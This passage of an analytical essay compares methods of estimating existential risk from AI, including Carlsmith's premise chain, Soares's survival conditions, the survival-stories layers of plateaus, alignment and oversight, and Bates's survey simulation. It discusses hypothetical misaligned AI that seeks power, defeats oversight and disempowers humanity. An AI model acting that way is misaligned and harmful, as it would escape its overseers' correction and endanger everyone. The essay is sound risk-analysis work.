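0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

The chance of survival is then 22.5 per cent and the chance of catastrophe 77.5 per cent, although none of the three answers seems especially pessimistic. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He wanted Carlsmith to reconcile a list of conditions necessary for catastrophe with a list of conditions necessary for survival.

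The two lists can't both be right with the credences attached to them. The risk is not far above 5 per cent if Carlsmith's premises cover nearly every route to catastrophe, but at least 77.5 per cent if survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. Either some of the credences are wrong or one of the lists includes items that aren't necessary.

Carlsmith questioned whether survival needs all three conditions. People might survive even if powerful AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that is not very competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. The total chance of survival depends heavily on the chance of surviving when any condition fails, which Soares's list sets to zero. If that chance is 30 per cent, and survival is certain when all the conditions hold, the total is 46 per cent, about double Soares's figure. If it is 60 per cent, the total is 69 per cent.

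In July 2022 Soares published a much longer list, in an essay arguing that ruin from AGI was more than 90 per cent likely within our lifetimes. He thought avoiding catastrophe would take an unlikely combination of events, though some people had taken him to mean that catastrophe itself would. The EA Forum's reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses this essay as its example of a disjunctive model and Carlsmith's report as its example of a conjunctive one. It adds that both kinds simplify, since a real disaster might result from A and B together, or from C alone.

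The essay lists sixteen conditions for survival under three headings. First, the state of the world has to allow a good outcome. For example, there must be a way to use early AGI to prevent others from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know about it and have time to carry it out. Second, researchers have to solve alignment, which means noticing every lethal problem early enough and doing much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the organisation that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, without splitting up or leaking the technology.

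Soares did not multiply the probabilities of his sixteen conditions for survival, because that would repeat the multiple-stage fallacy in the other direction. A civilisation that can meet one condition can probably meet others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting each condition, and that otherwise it has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each. Each condition then has a probability of 54.5 per cent, and multiplying sixteen of those gives 0.006 per cent. But the chance of meeting all sixteen is 4.4 per cent, more than 700 times as high. Soares accepted that lengthening the list could not lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. His high estimate of the risk therefore rests on that judgement, for which he cited the US government's response to COVID-19, and the length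 of the list adds little support.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere complained that the essay often stated what Soares believed but offered few mechanisms or counterarguments, leaving readers to judge by intuition whether each condition was necessary and how likely it was. He also doubted the comparison with COVID-19, because he expected the Department of Defense, which he thought much more competent, to handle threats from AGI. He cited the restrictions on exports of chip-making equipment to China as an example of what the government could do. He was tired of giving reasons for doubt, getting replies of uneven quality, and then seeing people seem to treat those replies as grounds for near-certainty of doom. A defender of the essay asked which replies he thought were wrong, and whether he was accusing Soares of giving doom the maximum probability.

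Some of the conditions look like weak grounds for pessimism. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a forum post, gives a probability of more than 95 per cent that a workable strategy for using AGI exists, if the other conditions hold, and treats the need for alignment researchers inside AGI development as more or less met already. Another reader noticed that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. That is roughly Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which he gave 40 per cent. A case for doom presented as disjunctive can thus depend on an unstated premise that every route to doom needs.

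### Reaching a safe state

Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, drew on board games to make a similar objection. Players of strategy games often aim for a "win condition", a position so strong that they can expect to win. Lifland wanted to ask how likely the world is to reach such a position with AI. For instance, the main developers might agree to slow down, use weaker but trustworthy systems to police dangerous ones, and do a lot of alignment research in the meantime.

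He thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask whether one particular system, or group of systems, would disempower humanity. Readers can then easily forget how many companies and governments could build such a system. If they instead ask how likely it is that nobody anywhere will deploy one, very high probabilities for some of the premises may no longer seem overconfident.

Carlsmith replied that the chance of a nearly ideal future was too broad a question, because it also covers misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that he could say more in his report about the need for a state in which no one deploys a disempowering system. Lifland answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes has to know which states would be stable.

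Taken literally, the premises already cover every developer, since a single reckless one can make the premise about a trillion dollars of damage true. Lifland's complaint is about what readers picture when they choose a probability. The 2070 deadline also leaves out the stability he asks about, since Carlsmith's calculation counts a world as safe if it reaches 2070 without a catastrophe, even if one careless laboratory could cause one the following year.

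### Routes that overlap

The calculation can also include the number of developers. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* uses a conjunction for each AGI project and a disjunction across all of them. For the first project, its author gives a 35 per cent chance that the AI plans in a way that would give it reasons to take over if misaligned, and a 25 per cent chance that people then fail to align it. Given both, the author puts the chance that it gets access to real-world resources at 75 per cent, and the chance that it is then powerful enough to cause doom at 80 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 5.25 per cent chance of doom from the first project, compared with the author's estimate of about 25 per cent for all projects over time.

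If n projects each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them go safely is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5.25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 24 per cent for five projects, 66 per cent for twenty and 93 per cent for fifty. The author expects a very large number of AGIs but stays at 25 per cent because developers should get better at alignment and monitoring with practice, and because the projects' outcomes are highly correlated. If the first few AGIs are safe because alignment is easy, the next fifty will probably be safe for the same reason.

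Correlation makes a large difference. Six independent routes with a 20 per cent chance each give a 74 per cent chance that at least one of them happens. Now suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that AI developers are careless. Each route has a 65 per cent chance if they are careless and a 5 per cent chance if they are not, which still averages 20 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

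0.25 × (1 − 0.35^6) + 0.75 × (1 − 0.95^6) = 0.448

or 45 per cent. It is lower because the routes cluster in the careless world, where one would have been enough. If the six routes always happened together, the answer would be only 20 per cent.

Ignoring such overlap can make almost anything look likely. Twenty routes at 10 per cent each give an 88 per cent chance that at least one happens, and anyone can raise that figure by listing more routes. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, since the calculation multiplies the probabilities that each route fails to happen. People rarely write the calculation out for AI, and more often call the case for doom disjunctive and leave listeners to infer that doom is probable. The mistake is then harder to catch because there are no numbers to check.

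The remedy is again to condition, this time by taking each route's probability given that the earlier routes have not happened. In the example with careless developers, if the first route has not happened, carelessness looks less likely, and the chance of the second falls from 20 per cent to below 12. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the probability of its second route to extinction by the probability that the first does not occur, then adds the two routes together. Even a correct sum needs an argument for how much danger each route adds when the others have not happened.

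### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, builds its estimate of AI risk around human survival. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world where AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The estimate covers a period of a few thousand years.

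The premise that AI will become extremely powerful could fail in two ways. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would protect people for long, since obstacles that last for decades may not last for millennia. They add that millions of AIs at roughly human level could be dangerous even without superintelligence. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Every country and company would have to give up large rewards while its rivals were tempted to continue. A bad enough accident might persuade them, but worse accidents are less likely. Accidents such as Three Mile Island did hold back nuclear power, but no accident has held back a technology for a thousand years.

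If extremely powerful AI arrives, alignment or oversight might still save people. Alignment here requires very little, because an AI that is indifferent to humans and studies mathematics all day would be safe enough. But AIs and humans may compete for resources, and humans will try to control the AIs. The philosophers also think indifference would not last, because if the AIs flew off into space and left people alone, companies would resume trying to build ones that stayed and were useful.

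Oversight means reliably detecting and disabling any system that aims to destroy humanity. Every safeguard has weak points, such as a tired operator or a faulty shutdown switch, and over thousands of years small risks accumulate. AI could help improve the safeguards, but AI systems would sometimes gain abilities that the safeguards couldn't yet handle, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

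Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes have to line up for an accident to happen. They multiply the probability that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives the layers 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chances of success gets

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.216

or a 21.6 per cent chance of destruction. The paper works out this case, the "alignment fan", and four others.

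| Chance that the layer works, if earlier ones failed | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

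The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio between their chances of survival, which differ only by a factor of about three.

The philosophers conclude from these calculations that the risk is significant, at least 5 per cent or so. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight must have at least a 75 per cent chance of saving it in the remaining cases to keep the risk no higher than 5 per cent, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. They think the difficulties with each story make that much confidence hard to justify. The argument works only for readers who accept those difficulties. A reader who gives the plateaus a 90 per cent chance needs to give alignment and oversight only a 50 per cent chance in the remaining cases.

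Although the paper is about survival, its arithmetic still treats destruction as a conjunction, because all four layers have to fail. The moderate optimist's probability of destruction is 1 in 16, which is what Soares would expect from four middling guesses. Splitting oversight into two layers, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, would lower it to about 3 per cent. Carlsmith's positive version had the same form.

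The two approaches differ in the outcome they assume by default. Debates about AI usually begin by assuming that humanity will survive, as Kate Vredenburgh points out in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), whereas the survival-story approach begins by assuming that powerful AI will destroy it. Any future that none of the four stories covers therefore counts as destruction, while Carlsmith's calculation treats any future outside its six premises as safe.

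| Breakdown | What needs every item on the list | How it counts a future the list overlooks | Catastrophe if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | Catastrophe | As survival | 1.6% |
| Soares's three conditions | Survival | As catastrophe | 87.5% |
| Four survival stories | Catastrophe | As catastrophe | 6.25% |

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum who has written a Carlsmith-style argument himself, regards the risk estimate from survival stories as an upper bound because it leaves out overlooked ways to survive, and estimates like Carlsmith's as lower bounds because they leave out overlooked routes to catastrophe.

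Dung's example of an overlooked story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He suggests that no one has destroyed humanity so far for much the same reason, since no individual is able to and a large group that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate. One could complete the list by adding "any other way of surviving", but Dung doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Soares's category of strange violations of Carlsmith's premises has the same problem.

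Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed that their method gives an upper bound, and were happy to add a world of many AIs as a fifth survival story. If that story had a 20 per cent chance of success after the other four had failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's answer from 6.25 to 5 per cent. In their hopeful version, aligned and misaligned AIs bargain, and humans get a share of resources that matches the share of AIs that are aligned. But the AIs might fight instead, and the aligned ones might be weaker.

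They doubted that other missing stories would change much. If you list the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, he probably won't stay away for one you left out. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

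Dung recommends using both methods together. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. But the bounds correct only for missing scenarios, so Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent could still be too high if his credences are too high. That figure is also far above the strong optimist's 0.01 per cent, but the gap shows only that two people with those views would disagree. The test requires one person to fill in both lists for the same outcome and the same deadline. At present, Carlsmith's list stops at 2070 and the survival stories cover thousands of years.

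## What happens when each premise gets a range instead of a single number

Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each premise, although his low and high estimates gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts on the EA Forum as Froolow, tried to carry this uncertainty through the whole multiplication. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a best estimate of 1.6 per cent and argues that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

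### The survey and the simulation

Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund. The fund estimated that, if AGI arrives, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 15 per cent, and gave 3 per cent as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. In 2022 Bates surveyed readers of LessWrong, the EA Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forty-two people replied, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

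He changed Carlsmith's chain to fit the contest. Respondents assumed that somebody had already invented AGI, and they had no 2070 deadline. An extra premise excluded cases where people deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task.

| Premise, assuming those above it | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
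| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the column | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates used the spread of people's answers to each premise as its range, rather than asking anyone for a range. A computer picked one person's answer at random, separately for each premise, and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times.

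The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper on why we see no aliens. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord repeatedly drew a random published estimate for each factor of the Drake equation and multiplied the estimates together. The median result was 100 detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but 30 per cent of the results were below one, so we should not be very surprised to see none.

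Bates's results also had a long tail at the low end. According to readers who quoted his chart, 33.2 per cent of the runs gave a risk below 1 per cent and 7.6 per cent gave one above 35 per cent. In the text of the essay, about 38 per cent of the runs are below 1 per cent and just over half are below 3 per cent.

The low results are common because one low answer can make the product of a whole run low. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent. A sixth answer of 100 per cent leaves the product at 1.3 per cent. A very high answer can't make up for a very low one, since multiplying by a probability never raises a number.

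Bates combined the 5,000 runs into a single figure by converting each probability to odds (75 per cent becomes 3 to 1, for example) and taking the geometric mean of the odds, which for n numbers is the nth root of their product. That mean, converted back to a probability, is 1.6 per cent. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the same runs is 9.65 per cent.

### Which average to bet on

In a reply to a commenter, Bates used a smaller example in which a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 3 or 33 per cent. The arithmetic mean for each premise is 18 per cent, so the product is 3.24 per cent. The geometric mean for each is the square root of 0.03 × 0.33, or just under 10 per cent, so the product is about 1 per cent.

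If the premises are independent, there are four equally likely cases. Both probabilities are low, giving a risk of 0.09 per cent, or one is low and the other high, which can happen in two ways and gives 0.99 per cent, or both are high, giving 10.89 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe is the average over the four cases:

(0.09 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 10.89) / 4 = 3.24

Suppose someone could run this situation 10,000 times, drawing the two probabilities afresh each time, and sold a ticket on each run that paid $100 if the catastrophe happened. She should expect to pay out on 324 tickets, for a total of about $32,400. If she used the geometric mean to set the price, she would charge $1 per ticket and take in $10,000.

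The geometric mean describes a typical case. In three of the four cases the risk is 0.99 per cent or less, so if she found out which case she was in, she would probably learn that the risk was under 1 per cent. But there is a one in four chance she would learn that it was more than three times her original estimate. So 3.24 per cent can be the right probability for a bet even though the risk is probably below 1 per cent.

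The same rule holds for any number of independent premises. The mean of the products equals the product of the means, so replacing each number with a range leaves the betting probability unchanged, provided the number was the mean of the range. For example, when a commenter asked Bates to multiply the arithmetic means of the answers in his survey, without any simulation, he got 9.74 per cent. The simulation gave 9.65 per cent, and the results differ only because of random draws and some missing answers.

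The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent, which Bates attributed to taking uncertainty into account, therefore depends on the kind of average he used. The figures in his survey table are also geometric means of odds, which give great weight to probabilities near 0 or 1. If one person says 50 per cent and another 99.9, the arithmetic mean is about 75 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 97. This weighting raises the total when each premise is averaged before multiplying, but lowers it when the averaging is done afterwards, because many of the products are close to zero.

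Sampling does change the answer in the Fermi case. Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example with 100 billion stars and nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives an expected 100 civilisations and almost no chance of an empty galaxy. Sampling the factors and taking the arithmetic average over the draws gives a 21.45 per cent chance of an empty galaxy. The two results differ because the expected number of civilisations can be high while the chance of having none is also high. This difference does not arise in Bates's calculation, where each run already gives the probability of the event in question.

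### Objections to the 1.6 per cent

One commenter showed that the headline figure of 1.6 per cent is inconsistent with the distribution it summarises. If there is a 7.6 per cent chance that the risk is at least 35 per cent, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent, so the total can't be as low as 1.6 per cent.

Another commenter, who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the contest, made the point with a bet on two coins. You win if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2 per cent or a 98 per cent chance of landing heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 per cent, with a mean of 25 per cent. If you gain $80 for winning and lose $20 otherwise, the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9 per cent, so anyone who relied on it would turn the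 bet down.

Bates replied that either average had reasonable arguments behind it and that he only weakly preferred the geometric one. He considered the distribution much more important than any single figure. But the choice mattered for the contest because 1.6 per cent was below the fund's 3 per cent mark and 9.65 per cent was well above it.

After FTX collapsed, Bates entered the essay in a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it won one of two third prizes, worth $25,000, from 135 entries. He added that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. When a commenter asked how the entries had affected Open Philanthropy's thinking, Schukraft said that together they had not moved the judges' views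 "a ton".

The dispute resumed in the comments on the announcement, where Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been 9.7 per cent. Ted Sanders at first called the averaging a sleight of hand, but softened his criticism after rereading the essay and seeing that Bates was combining different people's forecasts. Jaime Sevilla defended using the geometric mean of odds for that purpose, because it had performed best in tests on complex events whose outcomes were known. He thought treating the premises as independent was the more serious mistake, and said Bates should have calculated each person's overall probability before combining them.

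Bates had already done that calculation for another commenter. With his earlier results, it gives four possible answers from one survey:

| How the answers are multiplied | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled between respondents | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Shuffling lowers the arithmetic mean by nearly half, because it breaks up the sets of answers from people who were pessimistic about everything. Averaging Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's answers premise by premise had the same effect.

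Still, the choice of average makes a much larger difference, a factor of six or more in each row. Sevilla's evidence supports using the geometric mean to combine real people's forecasts, which would give 2.3 per cent. It does not support the 1.6 per cent from the shuffled runs, because those runs combine answers that no single respondent may have held together. If the runs represent worlds we might live in, as Bates described them, the arithmetic mean is the right one.

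Bates acknowledged that his method was very sensitive to links between premises, and estimated that these links might be lowering his result by about half. He did not think this invalidated his method when people's estimates differed by factors of ten or more. The answers in his survey were more correlated than chance would explain, but mostly on the alignment premise. When he merged some closely related premises, leaving four, very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed.

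A few extreme answers had a larger effect. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any premise less than 10 per cent, and one of them did so four times. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each premise, as a commenter suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6 to about 7 per cent. Bates called this an important limitation that he had overlooked. With those answers removed, low risks were still more common than high ones, but far fewer were extremely low.

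### What the distribution describes

Bates argued that the distribution matters because different worlds call for different plans. Suppose you buy a house and hear that homes in the area have a 10 per cent chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that the chance is 50 per cent for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1 per cent for the rest. If Smith wired your house, you should replace the wiring or sell, but otherwise you need to do almost nothing. The most useful first step is to find out who did the wiring, which you would not have thought to do if you had heard only the average.

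He thought funders should likewise spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. In his simulation, the most useful question for telling dangerous worlds from safe ones was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them. He thought that if we could establish that they had at least a 60 per cent chance of doing so, we would very probably be in a safe world.

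The house example works because Smith either did the wiring or did not, but no such fact underlies the survey. One commenter imagined two people who both put the chance of doom at 50 per cent. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1 per cent chance of doom, or very hard, with a 99 per cent chance. They have very different views about what kind of world we live in, but they give the survey the same answer. If all 42 respondents had shared the second person's view and answered 50 per cent, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty.

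The 33.2 per cent is the share of shuffled sets of answers that multiply to less than 1 per cent. To read it as the chance that we live in a safe world, we would have to assume that each respondent correctly described one possible world, and that our world's value for each premise comes from a respondent picked at random. A survey could better estimate that chance by asking people how likely they think alignment is to be easy, and what they would expect to happen if it is and if it isn't. Bates chose not to ask for distributions, and some respondents complained that a single number could not express their view.

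### Changing the structure

Sampling within one chain of premises can capture uncertainty about the numbers (parameter uncertainty), but not about which premises belong in the model and how they fit together (structural uncertainty). One commenter expected that the same survey would have given a far higher risk if applied to a list of conditions for survival like Soares's, and thought that result would be just as biased. Bates agreed that structure needed its own analysis. He said he had used Carlsmith's chain because the published arguments for a disjunctive view didn't include a worked-out model.

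He examined the structure of Carlsmith's argument in a second essay, which he also entered in the Open Philanthropy contest, though it did not win a prize. Carlsmith's chain, he wrote, is like a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes. He argued that this leaves out competing events. If researchers solve alignment or a nuclear war destroys civilisation first, an out-of-control AI can no longer cause the catastrophe.

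Bates's new model therefore gave each step a duration as well as a probability. It had three possible outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a catastrophe of another kind, and a solution to alignment complete enough to remove the risk. Thousands of simulations drew dates at random from the survey and recorded which outcome came first. Bates kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages so that any change in the result would come from the model's structure.

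The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only the median dates, the solution would always arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and the races included their forecasts. Delaying the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

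A fair amount of the probability moved to other disasters, so not all of the fall is good news. The model may also count optimism about alignment twice. A respondent who expected researchers to solve alignment in time could already have given a lower chance that AI would disempower humanity, and the race then lowers the risk again for the same reason. Bates did not regard his model as simply better than Carlsmith's. His model treats alignment as a single event that arrives with time, and it would mislead if progress depended mainly on money or expertise, or came in several steps.

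He offered the result as proof that a modest change in structure could matter as much as better estimates of the parameters, and thought an expert could easily find a larger effect. But he had found few structures to compare. For the first essay, he had searched the EA Forum and LessWrong for models that gave a probability to each step toward catastrophe. The eleven he found were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews that put different numbers into the same chain. When he asked other forum users what he had missed, nobody could name another finished model. They pointed him to the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which was building a more detailed one, and he expected it to fill the gap. By the time of the second essay, he believed the project had ended after FTX collapsed.

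## Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Bates's simulation, like any method of combining credences, depends on the answers people give. Critics often call those answers arbitrary, by which they mean different things. Some mean that nobody derived the numbers from data. Others mean that the numbers change with a person's mood or the wording of a question, that the premises are too vague to score, or that no forecaster has a track record that would justify trust. A forecast can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a bookmaker's odds on an unknown singer in a talent contest rest on almost no data, but anyone can score them when the contest ends.

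### Estimates without data

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), they accept only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: past observations of similar events, deduction from a model both sides trust, or the judgement of someone with a good track record.

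Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate may vary by 20 per cent or so depending on which drivers they choose, but that is good enough for setting a premium. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

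Deduction can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody knows of a comparable relation between small AI failures and large ones. The closest equivalent is predicting AGI by comparing computers with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the asteroid model, and at best it supports the premise about feasibility.

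They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the strength of a credence about a unique event, though not in principle to having such a credence. A government that limits the open release of AI models, for example, has to explain the restriction to the people and companies it harms, and "a forecaster said 10 per cent" is a weak explanation. Thorstad makes a similar demand, that the argument for AI risk should be as strong as the policy interest it has attracted. He has also complained that some defenders answer an objection by assigning the disputed claim a modest probability instead of giving a new argument for it. When the stakes are enormous, even a modest probability can be enough to support the conclusion.

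One reply to Thorstad was that he can't require everyone else to start from his low estimate and argue upward. Both sides have to give reasons for their estimates, and refusing to give any probability usually means acting as if it were zero. This reply seems right, but it doesn't support Carlsmith's 40 per cent on alignment over Thorstad's 0.1.

People usually defend the numbers by arguing that verbal claims rest on the same guesses without stating them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise such estimates, think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if all the estimates are unreliable. The pair's claim compares the risk with and without restrictions, so it requires a judgement about both, even if they never write the numbers down.

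But they doubt that numbers communicate any better. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. Still, the number made the disagreement clear. Someone who also estimates 15 per cent but finds it terrifying disagrees with Khan about how much risk is tolerable, and the two need not argue about how AI works.

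Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, imagined a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10 per cent. The sceptic gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1 per cent chance and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worrier gives the attack an 80 per cent chance and would move only to 10.2 per cent, because it was largely expected. The example is meant to show how numbers reveal a difference in outlook, but the sceptic's numbers contradict each other, which nobody could have noticed if the sceptic had said only "negligible" and "more worried". A 1 per cent chance of an attack, followed by a risk of one in a thousand, contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk, which is ten times the sceptic's estimate of that total.

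Policymakers need to know how much a measure would lower the risk, and an overall probability doesn't show this, even if it rests on better data. For an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if nobody intervenes. AI has no comparable baseline, because people have to build it, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. Splitting the risk into a chain of premises helps somewhat. If a measure halves the chance that a trillion-dollar failure grows into permanent disempowerment, and changes nothing else, it halves the total risk, whatever the other credences are. Policymakers would still need evidence that the measure has this effect.

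Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out a broader view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate species. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects, and they want society's resilience to be central to managing the risks. This focus on resilience fits the 2024 advice to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

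### Mood, wording and company

It is easier to prove that the numbers are unstable. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and AI researchers have given very different dates for nearly the same event when survey questions were worded differently.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who criticised Soares's essay on doom, thinks that people's social circles also affect their estimates. In a post about why high estimates make him uneasy, he wrote that a small group of clever people has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no group has put the same effort into arguments against. People whose first reaction is that the risk must be below one in a million will probably work on something else. Other members of his forecasting team compared the result to Christian apologetics, where apologists have an answer to every common objection and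 their opponents have often never heard those answers. Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, tend to raise their estimates.

One reader, who takes the risk more seriously than Sempere, replied that the debate is old enough for both sides to have found most of the important arguments. A one-sided search matters less once many arguments have been found, and anyone can now examine them directly. Sempere's point is still a good reason not to treat agreement within the group as independent confirmation, but we can't use it to estimate how wrong the group is.

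Another of his readers suspected that 5 per cent has become a way to say "can't rule it out". The relevant factors are uncertain by orders of magnitude, yet far more people seem to say 5 per cent than 0.1 per cent. If the reader is right, even someone who reached 5 per cent by multiplying probabilities may have been partly influenced by what already sounded reasonable.

Sempere's suggested remedy is to separate the probability a model gives from the probability a person should act on. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Carlsmith's concepts are sound enough to reason with, and that the risk is 2 per cent if they are not. The total is

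0.60 × 0.051 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.039

or 3.9 per cent. But if the risk in the second case is 20 per cent, the total is 11.1 per cent. Doubt about a model can therefore raise the answer as well as lower it. It also adds two more guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point in general terms: no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is.

Unstable numbers can still distinguish between very different opinions. Carlsmith's credence varies by a factor of ten, but his answer and Thorstad's differ by a factor of about 250,000. Even Sempere, after listing his doubts, gave a 40 per cent chance that people will be able to build advanced power-seeking AI by 2070 and a chance of doom of around 10 per cent, about twice Carlsmith's 2021 figure. If both of Sempere's numbers refer to 2070, he thinks such systems, once feasible, are about three times as dangerous as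 Carlsmith's credences imply.

### Premises too vague to score

Carlsmith admitted that his premises were too vague for a prediction market. Sempere worries about chaining such claims together. His example is a land value tax. Economists argue that this tax distorts nobody's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. The reasoning seems sound, but officials have to measure the land's value, and doing so may introduce distortion. Sempere thinks concepts such as AGI could fail in similar ways over ten or thirty years, and that a chain of reasoning built on them would fail too.

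Making a question more precise can also make the answer less informative. In 2024, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on Metaculus was a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96 per cent under that definition but thought it meant very little, because success in an exam doesn't even show whether a system can replace workers. They prefer forecasts of real effects, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI.

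Vague premises still have clear cases. If no AI system has done more than a few million dollars of damage by 2070, the premise about a trillion dollars of damage is false on any reading. "Strong incentives" is harder to score, because two people who disagreed about it could both claim to have been right. A phrase such as "significant risk" would be harder still.

### Forecasters without a record

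Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record can't justify a probability of existential risk that comes from neither data nor a model. Forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another, so a record of calling many elections correctly gives us no reason to believe someone's prediction that aliens will come next year. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

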